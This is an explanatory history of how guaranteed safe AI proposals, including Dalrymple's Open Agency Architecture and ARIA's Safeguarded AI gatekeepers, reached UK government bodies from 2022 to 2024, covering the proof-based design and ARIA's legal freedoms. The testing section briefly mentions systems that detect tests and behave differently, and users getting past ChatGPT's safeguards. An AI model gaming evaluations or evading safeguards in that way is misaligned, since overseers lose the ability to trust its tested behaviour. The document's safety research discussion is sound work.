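# How Guaranteed Safe AI Ideas Entered UK Government Circles, 2022–2024

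## What guaranteed safe AI is, and which UK bodies were involved

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building artificial intelligence systems with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. Under these proposals, a developer may deploy a system only after a checking procedure has shown, using an explicit mathematical description of the world, that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, gave the family its name and grouped under it research agendas dating back to 2020. A month earlier, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, had launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to fund one of those agendas. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, was the paper's first author and had set out an early version of the idea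 online in December 2022 under the name Open Agency Architecture.

Sixteen months is quick for an idea with little support. Dalrymple (2024) conceded in *Safeguarded AI*, the document that made the case for the programme, that people commonly thought such guarantees impossible or impractical. Tracing how the idea reached a public funder means distinguishing a guarantee from several weaker things that can be mistaken for one. It also means separating the officials who tested AI models from the agency that funded Safeguarded AI, since they answered to different people.

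### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the outside world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, often by setting an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

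The world model is the unusual component. Engineers can prove some things about a neural network without one, for instance that a small change to its input will not change its output by much. But harm happens when a person or machine acts on the output, so a proof about harm has to cover what happens then. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though it can omit others, and that it err towards including too many possibilities where feasible.

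The model also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Some unknowns can be given a probability, such as whether a component will fail. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for unknowns whose probabilities nobody can credibly state. For these, the model lists the possibilities and the verifier must check every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since a model that predicted people accurately would amount to a general AI.

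An example specification in Dalrymple's ARIA document requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have been harmed had the AI done nothing. The comparison with inaction excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague in borderline cases, and that a measurable proxy for it may work in ordinary use but fail once a powerful system optimises against it. This is less of a problem for narrow tasks. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots, whereas a specification that stopped a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice would need a model of much of human life.

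In the best case, the verifier produces a proof certificate, which records the reasoning behind a guarantee in a form that a simple, trusted program can check. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, which Dalrymple wants to give to powerful AI models that nobody fully trusts. This is tolerable because the program rejects wrong proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checking program can be a few hundred lines of code, so people need to understand only that code and don't have to read the proof. ARIA uses the term "gatekeeper" for an AI-built safeguard that works on this principle and lets another AI act only within proven limits.

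### A worked example: the electricity grid

Suppose an AI controller balances an electricity grid. All the numbers in this example are invented. The specification is that the chance of a blackout on any one day must be below 1 in 10,000. The world model is really a set of models: demand may stray up to 15% from the forecast, wind output may fall anywhere in a stated band, and no more than two transmission lines may be out at once. The verifier certifies a bound of 6 in 100,000 for every model in the set. In symbols, close to those Dalrymple uses:

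for every C in I, P(blackout in a day | C) ≤ 0.00006

Here I is the whole set of conditions and C is any one of them. The bound is under the limit, so the controller may run. Over a year, the same daily ceiling still allows about a 2% chance of at least one blackout.

The certificate behind that figure could be a single formula, such as a barrier certificate, which is one of the types Dalrymple lists as useful. In a probabilistic version, an AI proposes a function B that gives every possible state of the grid a score of zero or more. The checker then confirms that B is at least 1 in every blackout state, that B is at most 0.00006 in every permitted starting state, and that under the controller the expected score never rises from one moment to the next, whichever model in the set is true. By a standard theorem of probability, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is then no higher than the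 starting score, which is at most 0.00006. Checking these properties is much easier than finding B, which may be very hard.

The guarantee no longer applies if the grid's real conditions fall outside the modelled set. When a storm takes out three lines at once, the true chance of a blackout might be one in a million or one in two, and the certificate doesn't show which. Suppose engineers judge that the grid leaves the modelled set on 1 day in 1,000. The overall chance of a blackout could then be as high as 0.001 + 0.00006, or about 1 in 940, which is more than ten times the limit, even if the proof has no errors. To keep the total under 1 in 10,000, they would have to believe that such days come no more than 4 times in 100,000, or roughly once in 68 years. They would have to estimate that figure from records, physics and judgement, because no verifier supplies it.

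Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with a formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a system proven to meet its specification over n steps will do so in reality. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and n at 365, that comes to about 69%. Monitors can recover some of the lost confidence by watching for signs that conditions have left the modelled range and switching to a simpler backup, as the same paper describes for self-driving cars. Even so, in the May 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, which she wrote as the programme's director, Nora Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people still have to read.

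One could object to the whole approach on the grounds that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. That seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate modelling is possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's model might be in a form that no human could audit, and most versions of the scheme depend on people auditing the model.

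### Testing, and the levels in between

The common alternative is an evaluation, which tests a trained model on a finite set of tasks or prompts to find dangerous abilities or behaviour. Suppose the same grid controller runs for 10,000 independent simulated days, again an invented figure, without a blackout. If the true daily chance of a blackout were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the daily chance of a blackout is below about 3 in 10,000, which is three times the limit.

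About 30,000 clean days would bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, which is practical in a simulator but would take 82 years on a real grid. More importantly, the bound holds only for conditions like those tested. It describes an average over the days the testers sampled, while the certificate sets a ceiling for each condition in the set, including rare ones that no sample would include. A simulator also contains assumptions about the grid, so the testers still need a world model.

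With language models, the gap between tested and actual conditions is wider. Users can phrase a request in endless ways and, as Dalrymple points out, can build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They add a more troubling case, in which a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves accordingly. Even a long record of passed tests would then be weak evidence that the system is safe.

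*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places testing and proof on a single scale of verifiers, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 3 are tests: improvised, then standardised, then partly randomised. At Levels 4 and 5, an automated tool searches for inputs that make the system fail, using only the system's outputs at Level 4 and also its internal states at Level 5. Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee that the search would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the search stops. Level 9 is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the certified one. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to read and check.

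"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes only Levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees, but its formal definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits the asymptotic guarantees found at Levels 6 and 7. This definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, so two officials could both approve of "quantitative safety guarantees" with quite different things in mind.

World models have a scale too, from 0 to 5. At Level 0, assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is an opaque simulator learned from data. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models that people can check against models from published science. Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible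 world. The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7, with hand-written rules for limited properties at Level 3 and a complete encoding of everything humans might want at Level 7.

The grid example combines a Level 3 world model, a Level 3 specification and a Level 9 verifier. Mixing levels is normal, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect stronger models of sensors than of social life. But a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator would rely on a model nobody had inspected, however rigorous the reasoning.

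### The UK bodies

ARIA and the government's AI testing team worked on opposite principles, although both were funded through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and can look like one effort from outside. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), decisions on ARIA's programmes are "set by ARIA, not ministers". Ministers kept control of ARIA's funding and most of its non-executive appointments, and they can give it directions on national security grounds. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* provides for all these powers.

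The Frontier AI Taskforce, which assessed risks from the most capable AI models, was part of DSIT. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government, but under ordinary Treasury controls, with DSIT's most senior official accountable for its spending. Its chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* first assigned the money more broadly, to AI infrastructure and public service procurement. By June 2023, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave priority to safety research. That November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out its remit.

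| Body | Who controlled it | What it could fund | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Its own board and staff, within the limits of the 2022 Act | Research, through grants, loans, investments or prizes, in the UK or abroad | Act passed February 2022; legal existence from January 2023 |
| DSIT | The Technology Secretary | ARIA's grant, the Taskforce and its successor, other research and computing | February 2023 |
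| Prime Minister's office | The Prime Minister (Rishi Sunak until July 2024) | It set priorities and announced money; the Taskforce's spending went through DSIT's accounts | Long before this period |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | Its chair, under the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary | AI infrastructure and public service uses at first, then evaluations and safety research, from an initial £100 million | April 2023, as the Foundation Model Taskforce |
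| AI Safety Institute | DSIT, with the Taskforce's chair staying on | Evaluations and safety research, including directions that others had neglected | November 2023 |

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public record of how its staff made their choices about the programme consists largely of what ARIA chose to publish. DSIT, however, may release information it holds about ARIA.

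Andy Burnham's government dissolved DSIT in 2026, moving science to an enlarged business department and AI to the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Heloise Dunlop called this a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. The Institute, which had been part of DSIT and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, continued after the department closed. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* in September 2026.

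### Chronology, February 2022 to the end of 2024

- 24 February 2022. The ARIA Act received Royal Assent, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022).
- December 2022. Dalrymple published the Open Agency Architecture.
- 25 January 2023. ARIA came into legal existence, by the commencement notes to the UK Parliament's Act. Five days earlier the Business Secretary, Grant Shapps (2023), in *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, had told a Commons committee chair that £800 million backed the agency.
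- 7 February 2023. Sunak created DSIT, a change set out in the UK government's *Making government deliver for the British people* (2023).
- 24 April 2023. The UK government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 18 June 2023. The UK government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair.
- 7 September 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce took that name and published its first progress report.
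- 26 October 2023. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a date given by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.
- 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Institute opened on the second day, with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
- 23 November 2023. ARIA published an opportunity space, its term for an area it has marked as promising, by Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*.
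- February 2024. Dalrymple published the first version of the programme thesis, the public document in which an ARIA programme director argues for a programme.
- 11 April 2024. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, as reported that day in The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) bears the date 12 November but describes the same launch, with £59 million over four years and a first call worth £3.5 million.
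- May 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues published the paper that named guaranteed safe AI.
- July 2024. Labour took office after a general election, and the Cabinet Office announced a larger DSIT under a new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle. Applicants to the programme's first call, on theory, were due to hear from ARIA on 10 July.
- 15 October 2024. ARIA issued an official notice for a further call, on the social side of the programme.
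- 18 November 2024. Results fell due for a call on applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

The May 2024 paper that gave the field its name cannot have introduced the idea to ARIA, which had published its thesis three months earlier. ARIA's opportunity space came out three weeks after the Bletchley summit, but the dates alone don't show whether the summit influenced it.

### What "entering government" can mean

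The phrase "entered UK government circles" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest claim is that officials knew of the idea. A briefing, a meeting note or a citation in an official paper would show this. A shared committee is not enough evidence, because its members may never have discussed the idea.

ARIA, a public agency, committed £59 million of public money to the work. Ministers do not set ARIA's portfolio, so the commitment is evidence that ARIA's staff thought the work was worth trying. It does not show whether anyone in the Prime Minister's office or DSIT agreed, or had looked at the work closely.

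The hardest claim to support is that the idea shaped policy. The evidence would have to be a law, regulation, purchasing rule or official test standard requiring developers to show a proven bound on harm, or at least a documented decision that the idea changed. The AI Safety Institute could not have imposed such a requirement without ministers, even if all its researchers had favoured guarantees. DSIT stated at the outset that the Institute was not a regulator, would not determine regulation, and would not use its evaluations to designate any system "safe".

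## How the 2022 Act moved research choices from ministers to ARIA's staff

ARIA could fund Safeguarded AI without a minister having to agree that the idea was sound. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, had campaigned for an agency with that kind of freedom. Parliament created one in February 2022, and a later agreement between ARIA and its sponsoring department set out much of the detail.

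### The campaign for a British ARPA

Cummings wanted a British version of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which paid for the computer network that became the basis of the internet. One of his 2018 blog posts came with a 47-page essay, according to The Conversation, and his WhatsApp profile apparently listed his priorities as "Get Brexit done, then ARPA". He admired how little stood between a scientist with an idea and the money. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), he described an ARPA manager winning support for the network by wandering into the director's office for a chat. His principle was that "individuals have to be able to place bets, not committees".

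Cummings also gave the committee his account of how the British agency began. He said Johnson came to his living room on the Sunday before becoming Prime Minister in July 2019 and asked him to work in Downing Street. Cummings set four conditions: get Brexit done, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity", and support him in changing how Whitehall worked. Johnson said "Deal". Nobody else was in the room, so the story rests on Cummings's word, but a plan for the agency appeared in the Queen's Speech that October. Times Higher Education's *Tories plan UK science funding agency modelled on US Darpa* (2019) reported academics' concern about the plan.

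Brexit and then the pandemic delayed the plan. Cummings said that Treasury officials suddenly argued in autumn 2020 that the agency did not need its own Act, because they feared that every other public body would want the same freedoms. He had left Downing Street by the time the government introduced the Bill on 2 March 2021. The Commons finished considering it on 7 June, and the Lords considered it from 2 November 2021 to 10 January 2022, according to the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill returns to the Lords* (2022).

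Kealey (2021) disputed the history behind ARIA, arguing in *History suggests the ‘British ARPA’ will be a wasteful failure* that ARPA had come out of one US government failure and had led only to more failures.

*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), a UK government policy statement published that March, used an invented example to explain how the agency was meant to work. An industrial engineer applies to ARIA with a plan for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks, ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. When that succeeds, ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. She can start and stop projects at will, and each decision needs approval only from the director of her technical office and the chief executive. No minister is involved in the example, and the government left it to ARIA's leaders to decide whether to use peer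 review. Safeguarded AI closely resembles this example, except that its goal is a gatekeeper rather than a flying machine and its budget is about three times as large.

### What the law allowed ARIA to do

Section 2 of the Act lets ARIA carry out, commission or support research in any science or technology, including the social sciences. ARIA must "have regard to" the benefit to the UK, which means it only has to consider that benefit. Because the benefit can be to economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life, almost any serious research programme could meet this requirement.

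Under Section 3, ARIA may give "particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. According to the policy statement, most programmes were expected to miss their aims. Cummings told MPs that roughly one project in three might work out brilliantly, then added that the true odds were probably worse. Guaranteed safe AI was widely doubted, which could easily have led a more conventional funder to reject a proposal, but ARIA could treat such doubt as normal.

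The provision that did most for individual scientists is paragraph 13 of Schedule 1, which lets ARIA delegate any of its functions to an authorised member of staff, to whatever extent and on whatever terms it decides. The Act does not mention programme managers, whom ARIA came to call programme directors, so it did not require the agency to give individuals large budgets, but it allowed ARIA's leaders to do so, and they did. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes three-year appointments, with a possible two-year extension, in which a director defines a vision and then shapes and funds a programme.

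ARIA's permission to delegate had practical effect because the Treasury did not have to clear every programme. In its framework agreement with the agency, DSIT accepted a single business case for the whole of ARIA's first funding settlement, and neither the department nor the Treasury required further ones. Cummings told the committee that the Treasury had once tried to impose its business case process on funding for pure mathematics, and that officials emailed one another about it for eight months before dropping the idea.

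ARIA still needed approval for spending that exceeded its delegated limits or might count as "novel, contentious or repercussive" (the Treasury's term for payments that could set a costly precedent is "repercussive"). But the agreement adds that investing in novel or contentious research should not count as such spending, so a programme would not need approval just because its science was unusual.

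Pay was another obstacle, since ARIA hoped to hire from industry. The Chancellor allowed it to exceed the Treasury's approval thresholds for senior salaries in 24 posts for ten years. Four were for executives and the other 20 for programme managers, scientists and heads of unit.

The exemption from procurement rules probably mattered less to Safeguarded AI. Schedule 3 excluded ARIA from the definition of a "contracting authority", so its staff could buy equipment and services without running the usual competitions. But a research grant is not normally a purchase, so procurement law would not have covered most grants even without the exemption.

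Science|Business' *UK takes second shot at appointing a boss* (2022) reports that the government confirmed the £800 million budget in March 2020 and that it had to last until 2025–26. Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about 7% of that, although the programme's four years run past 2025–26. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, was spending about £8 billion a year. Cummings thought £800 million was enough to begin with and that freedom mattered more than the amount.

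ARIA's arrangements were unusual because they let a scientist arrive with their own proposal and spend tens of millions of pounds on it. The government did not need them to fund AI safety, since the AI Safety Institute did so from inside a department.

### The powers ministers kept

| Subject | What ministers can do | Limits in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Appoint the chair, the first chief executive and most other non-executive members | The chair appoints later executives, and ministers can block or remove an executive only on national security grounds |
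| Money | Make grants to ARIA and attach conditions | None on what the conditions may cover |
| National security | Give ARIA directions, which it must follow | The minister must consider them "necessary or expedient" for national security |
| Information | Require ARIA to hand over information connected with their role | Data protection law and legal privilege |
| Closure | Dissolve ARIA by regulations | Not for ten years after the Act passed, and only if both Houses approve |

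Graham Stringer, a Labour member of the committee, thought the Bill would let the government take control of the agency at any time. Cummings agreed there were too many restrictions. He wanted the agency to have a director, at most four trustees, and no ministers involved in its spending.

On its face, section 4 of the Act allowed a minister to make ARIA's grant conditional on work in a chosen field. The promise that ARIA would choose its own programmes comes from the policy statement and the framework agreement, and the agreement gives no legal powers. The UK government and the three devolved governments signed a further agreement on ARIA's independence, but that was also a statement of political intent. ARIA's freedom to choose its research subjects therefore depended largely on ministers keeping their word, though the ten-year bar on closing the agency gave it some protection.

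Under section 5 as worded, ministers could have used the national security power to push ARIA towards AI safety as well as away from it. The policy statement described the power more narrowly, as a way to halt or prevent work that threatened the national interest.

Ministers had the most influence in choosing who would run the agency at the start. In February 2022 the government named Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, as chief executive. He withdrew the following month for personal reasons. The Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, then appointed Ilan Gur on 19 July, as the UK government announced in *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*.

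Gur, a materials scientist by training, had been one of the first programme directors at ARPA-E, the American energy agency built on the ARPA model, so he had already done the job he would be hiring for at ARIA. He had also founded Activate, a non-profit that helps scientists bring their research to market. On the same day as Gur's appointment, Kwarteng made Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who later advised the government on AI, ARIA's chair.

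By the time ARIA was legally established in January 2023, its board also included Government Chief Scientific Adviser Patrick Vallance, former Vaccine Taskforce chair Kate Bingham and Nobel Prize-winning chemist David MacMillan, according to SCI, a society for the chemical industry.

Cummings had told MPs that this choice of people was the main safeguard, and more or less the only one. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member, asked how five people at the top would avoid falling for the "tinfoil hat brigade". Cummings answered that the five should be picked very carefully, because nobody had ever found a substitute for funders with good taste in ideas and people. Under the policy statement, the chief executive would recruit the first programme managers. Gur's hiring decisions would therefore largely determine which subjects received money. Kwarteng's announcement did not mention AI.

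### The freedom of information dispute

MPs generally welcomed ARIA, but the House of Lords Library's briefing on the Bill recorded worries about its purpose, its make-up and how it would answer for its decisions. The main complaint was that the Freedom of Information Act 2000 would not cover it. That Act lets anyone request information a public body holds, and the body must release it unless an exception applies.

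ARIA would spend public money on the judgement of a few people, with no minister answerable for each choice and perhaps without peer review, so outsiders had more reason than usual to want to see its papers. Cummings had said ARIA needed "extreme freedom", and Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked him how to stop that freedom from sending money to people with connections. He replied that elaborate procedure had made cronyism worse in American defence purchasing, that General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project without cronyism, often on a handshake, and that existing funders already rewarded the well connected. Monaghan objected that the Manhattan Project had a specific target, which ARIA would not. Cummings answered that the ARPA of the 1960s had no such target either and was also largely free of cronyism. Even if he was right about both, he had given only two examples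 and had picked them for their success.

The government argued that ARIA would be a small body with little administrative capacity, and so should be spared the burden of handling freedom of information requests. It said ARIA would volunteer information about its work and the National Audit Office would examine its accounts every year. The workload argument is weak, because even parish councils with one part-time clerk have to answer requests, and the law lets public bodies refuse those that would cost too much. The audit is a check on misuse of money, but an auditor would not normally ask why ARIA had chosen one scientific idea over another.

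ARIA is exempt because Parliament did not add it to the bodies that the 2000 law covers; no clause in the 2022 Act grants the exemption outright. Schedule 3 of the Act amends several other laws so that "public authority" means a body covered by the 2000 law or ARIA, and naming ARIA separately would be redundant if the 2000 law already covered it.

ARIA does have to disclose some information. Under the framework agreement, it must name everyone who receives programme funding, except where national security prevents it, and show how the money is split between regions. It must also answer requests for environmental information, which fall under separate rules. Its annual report and accounts go to Parliament, as the *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) did in July 2025. The Act also makes ARIA's papers public records, so some of them should eventually reach the National Archives.

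These sources can show who received money and roughly what for. They are unlikely to show which rival proposals ARIA's leaders turned down, how likely they thought success was, or who recommended whom. Anyone seeking that information has to ask bodies other than ARIA. Universities that received grants must answer freedom of information requests. DSIT's old files may also be worth requesting, because ARIA agreed to show the department announcements involving significant programme funding in advance. However, ARIA did not have to send DSIT papers to help the department answer a request.

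Outsiders cannot request from ARIA the emails and meeting notes that might show an outside adviser pressing it to fund provable safety. If no published document shows an adviser doing this, that is only weak evidence that none did.

### Whether the Act's sponsors had AI safety in mind

Cummings was worried about AI well before ARIA existed. In March 2019, four months before he entered Downing Street, he wrote at length in *On the referendum #31* about machines more intelligent than people, and asked how anyone could "GUARANTEE" (his capitals) that they would be aligned with humanity's interests (Cummings, 2019). He strongly recommended a paper by Steve Omohundro on building "provably safe but limited autonomous systems" using formal methods, which are techniques for mathematically proving things about software. He also praised an essay on AI by Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the Frontier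 AI Taskforce.

So the man most responsible for ARIA had publicised a forerunner of guaranteed safe AI almost three years before the Act passed. But the post gives little evidence of a link to Safeguarded AI. Its reading list includes his essay on ARPA as a model for high-risk research. To reduce the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though, he called for different habits among powerful people, a new institution "with global reach", and pressure from public opinion. He did not propose a national research funder for this purpose, and he wrote that AI safety had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world".

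Two years later, he had an obvious chance to connect the two subjects in front of MPs but avoided doing so. Discussing the agency's mission, he said he would not import "buzzwords like AI, quantum, net zero". As an example of something worth funding, he suggested combining home testing, genetic sequencing and mRNA vaccines against future pandemics. Asked which threats justified more spending on science, he named pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons set to launch on warning.

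He may have hoped privately that ARIA would take up AI safety, but he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his own views on what it should study had no real value, and that he would refuse a job there. The circle he drew on also seems to have been interested in how to organise research. One of the outsiders he brought into Downing Street in 2020 told Statecraft that the two had met through a network of people interested in the early ARPA and Bell Labs.

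The official case for the agency does not mention AI safety. The UK government's policy statement named AI only as an example of a general-purpose technology, alongside quantum computing and robotics. An MP or peer may have raised AI safety during the ten months of debate, but the Act names no field of research. DSIT later wrote one subject, the environment, into the framework agreement. Under an amendment of April 2023, recorded in DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), ARIA would have regard to its projects' contribution to climate targets, "without prejudice" to its freedoms.

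In July 2020, however, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton, from research centres at Oxford and Cambridge that studied extreme risks, sent the Commons committee a submission asking for the proposed agency to focus on biological risks, risks from AI, and forecasting. Their suggestions for AI included formal verification, which they described as using mathematical methods to prove that a system will operate as intended. They expected a gap between research on formal verification and its practical use.

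This submission is the nearest thing to guaranteed safe AI in the agency's early history, though it did not ask for a world model. There is little sign that it had any influence. The committee received the proposal, but the government chose to give the agency no focus areas.

Bostrom and colleagues also wanted programme managers to have sole responsibility for funding decisions, which is closer to what happened. This was already DARPA's practice, and ministers already meant to copy it. Bostrom and colleagues were more cautious about it than Cummings. They cited ARPA's part in creating chemical defoliants such as Agent Orange as an example of the harm that can follow when programme officers act unilaterally, and asked for a mechanism to review every proposal in advance for ethical and social problems.

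The Act did not favour provable safety over other research concerns. ARIA used the same powers to hire Suraj Bramhavar, whose programme, Scaling Compute, set out to make AI hardware far cheaper. The idea of provable safety therefore had to come from somebody ARIA hired, or from whoever persuaded ARIA to hire them.

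## How David Dalrymple and his proposal came to ARIA

David Dalrymple, better known online as davidad, brought the idea of provable safety to ARIA. He had been publicly arguing for a version of it for almost nine months when the agency named him one of its first eight programme directors in September 2023.

### From worm brains to AI safety

Dalrymple studied computer architecture and programming languages at MIT, then biophysics and neuroinformatics at Harvard, according to Protocol Labs, a software company where he later worked. He led an international project on the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with personal grants from the Google co-founder Larry Page and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. He was also a senior engineer at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin.

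At Protocol Labs he turned to longer-term research and often visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which both worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He became a research fellow in technical AI safety at the Oxford institute. Its director, Nick Bostrom, had co-written the 2020 submission asking MPs to focus the proposed agency on AI risk and formal verification. Dalrymple was not a co-author.

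Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology who was also at Oxford, described a related scheme in *The Open Agency Model*. He thought researchers worried too much about a single AI that sets its own plans and carries them out in secret. For a big job such as building a factory or developing a drug, he proposed that some AI models suggest plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. People would steer the work throughout. He stressed that he was dividing up roles and not ability, so very powerful models could fill every role.

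In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie reported in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that Dalrymple took the name "open agency" and many of his broad ideas from Drexler. Dalrymple had proofread their explanation. *Open Agency Architecture*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, credits both men. Drexler relied on independent critics to catch a bad plan, whereas Dalrymple wanted a proof.

### The December 2022 post

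On 20 December 2022 Dalrymple posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish ideas before, or instead of, writing papers. He called it an early draft. He wanted an AI system that could "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating a worse danger itself. That period is roughly the years in which somebody might build an AI that destroys or overpowers humanity. The system might have to build infrastructure on a planetary scale.

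The plan separates learning about the world, planning and acting. AI services first build a world model from scientific data and help people state which outcomes they want or refuse to accept. A planner then uses the model to search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that satisfies those preferences well. Nothing acts in the real world until these steps are finished, so that people can inspect the model and the preferences first.

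Dalrymple gave MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as an example of a system with this separation. MuZero plays Go extremely well, so the separation doesn't have to make an AI weak. But he admitted that its designers had not trained the model to make sense to humans.

In the fuller version, AI services draft pieces of the world model and people check them, much as programmers review one another's code. Some services search for problems, such as a future that would satisfy everybody's stated wishes but still appal them. Since people disagree about what they want, a bargaining program chooses a policy that can't be changed to benefit one party without making another worse off. The parties then vote on whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the policy delegates short, limited tasks to simpler systems.

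Dalrymple named four assumptions behind his proposal. One, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people and AI can produce a sufficiently accurate world model, and that a group of people can understand it as fully as scientists understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie compared the model to a cross between Google Earth and a couple of video games. It would have to cover chemistry and everything built on it, but no new physics, because an AI that had passed the checks would be too cautious to try risky physics experiments. Building the model might require going through 2 million scientific papers, but Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

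He also wanted the model to use infra-Bayesianism, a version of probability theory that allows for Knightian uncertainty. As far as Kolly and Segerie knew, nobody had ever run a simulation based on it. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, told them that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts setting it out.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can write an understandable list of harms, that an AI can feasibly keep every harm on it close to zero, and that humanity very probably survives if it does. The list can leave out most of what people value. Dalrymple compared this to protecting someone's ears by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music. He hoped to define the harms as breaches of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and its surroundings. An AI under such rules could protect people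 from violence and pandemics, but it probably couldn't cure cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary and the AI would have to cross it.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that a verifier could check a trained policy of this size, with powerful AI guiding the search for a proof. Kolly and Segerie took some hope from recent progress, as the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and of a million in 2022. Verifying an agent that acts over time was harder, and researchers had managed it only in simple settings such as Atari games. Dalrymple also had to assume that the method would be ready soon enough for AI developers to prefer it to what they were already doing, which was partly a guess about how companies would behave.

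Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the last assumption, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, which is that developers can train capable agents to work within a time limit and not lock the world into a permanent state. Suppose a robot earns a point for each minute of useful work in its first hour and loses a point for each minute it is still running after that. It can score at most 60, and only by stopping on time. This lets people set in advance when an agent will stop, but not shut it down whenever they choose.

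The timer's length was less settled. Dalrymple suggested "some number of decades" for the top-level policy, whereas Kolly and Segerie's example was a week. This matters because the list of harms is deliberately incomplete, and Kolly and Segerie thought relying on such a list for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple argued that if any of the assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model-checking, since everyone would notice if no proof was found, but less so for the world model, because the proof may succeed even if the modellers overlook some way for things to go wrong.

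### Early objections

Dalrymple anticipated criticism by adding a set of questions and answers under the post, including one about how he would respond to Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had already criticised Drexler's idea of splitting AI into separate services. He thought that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general AI to have "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all) in there".

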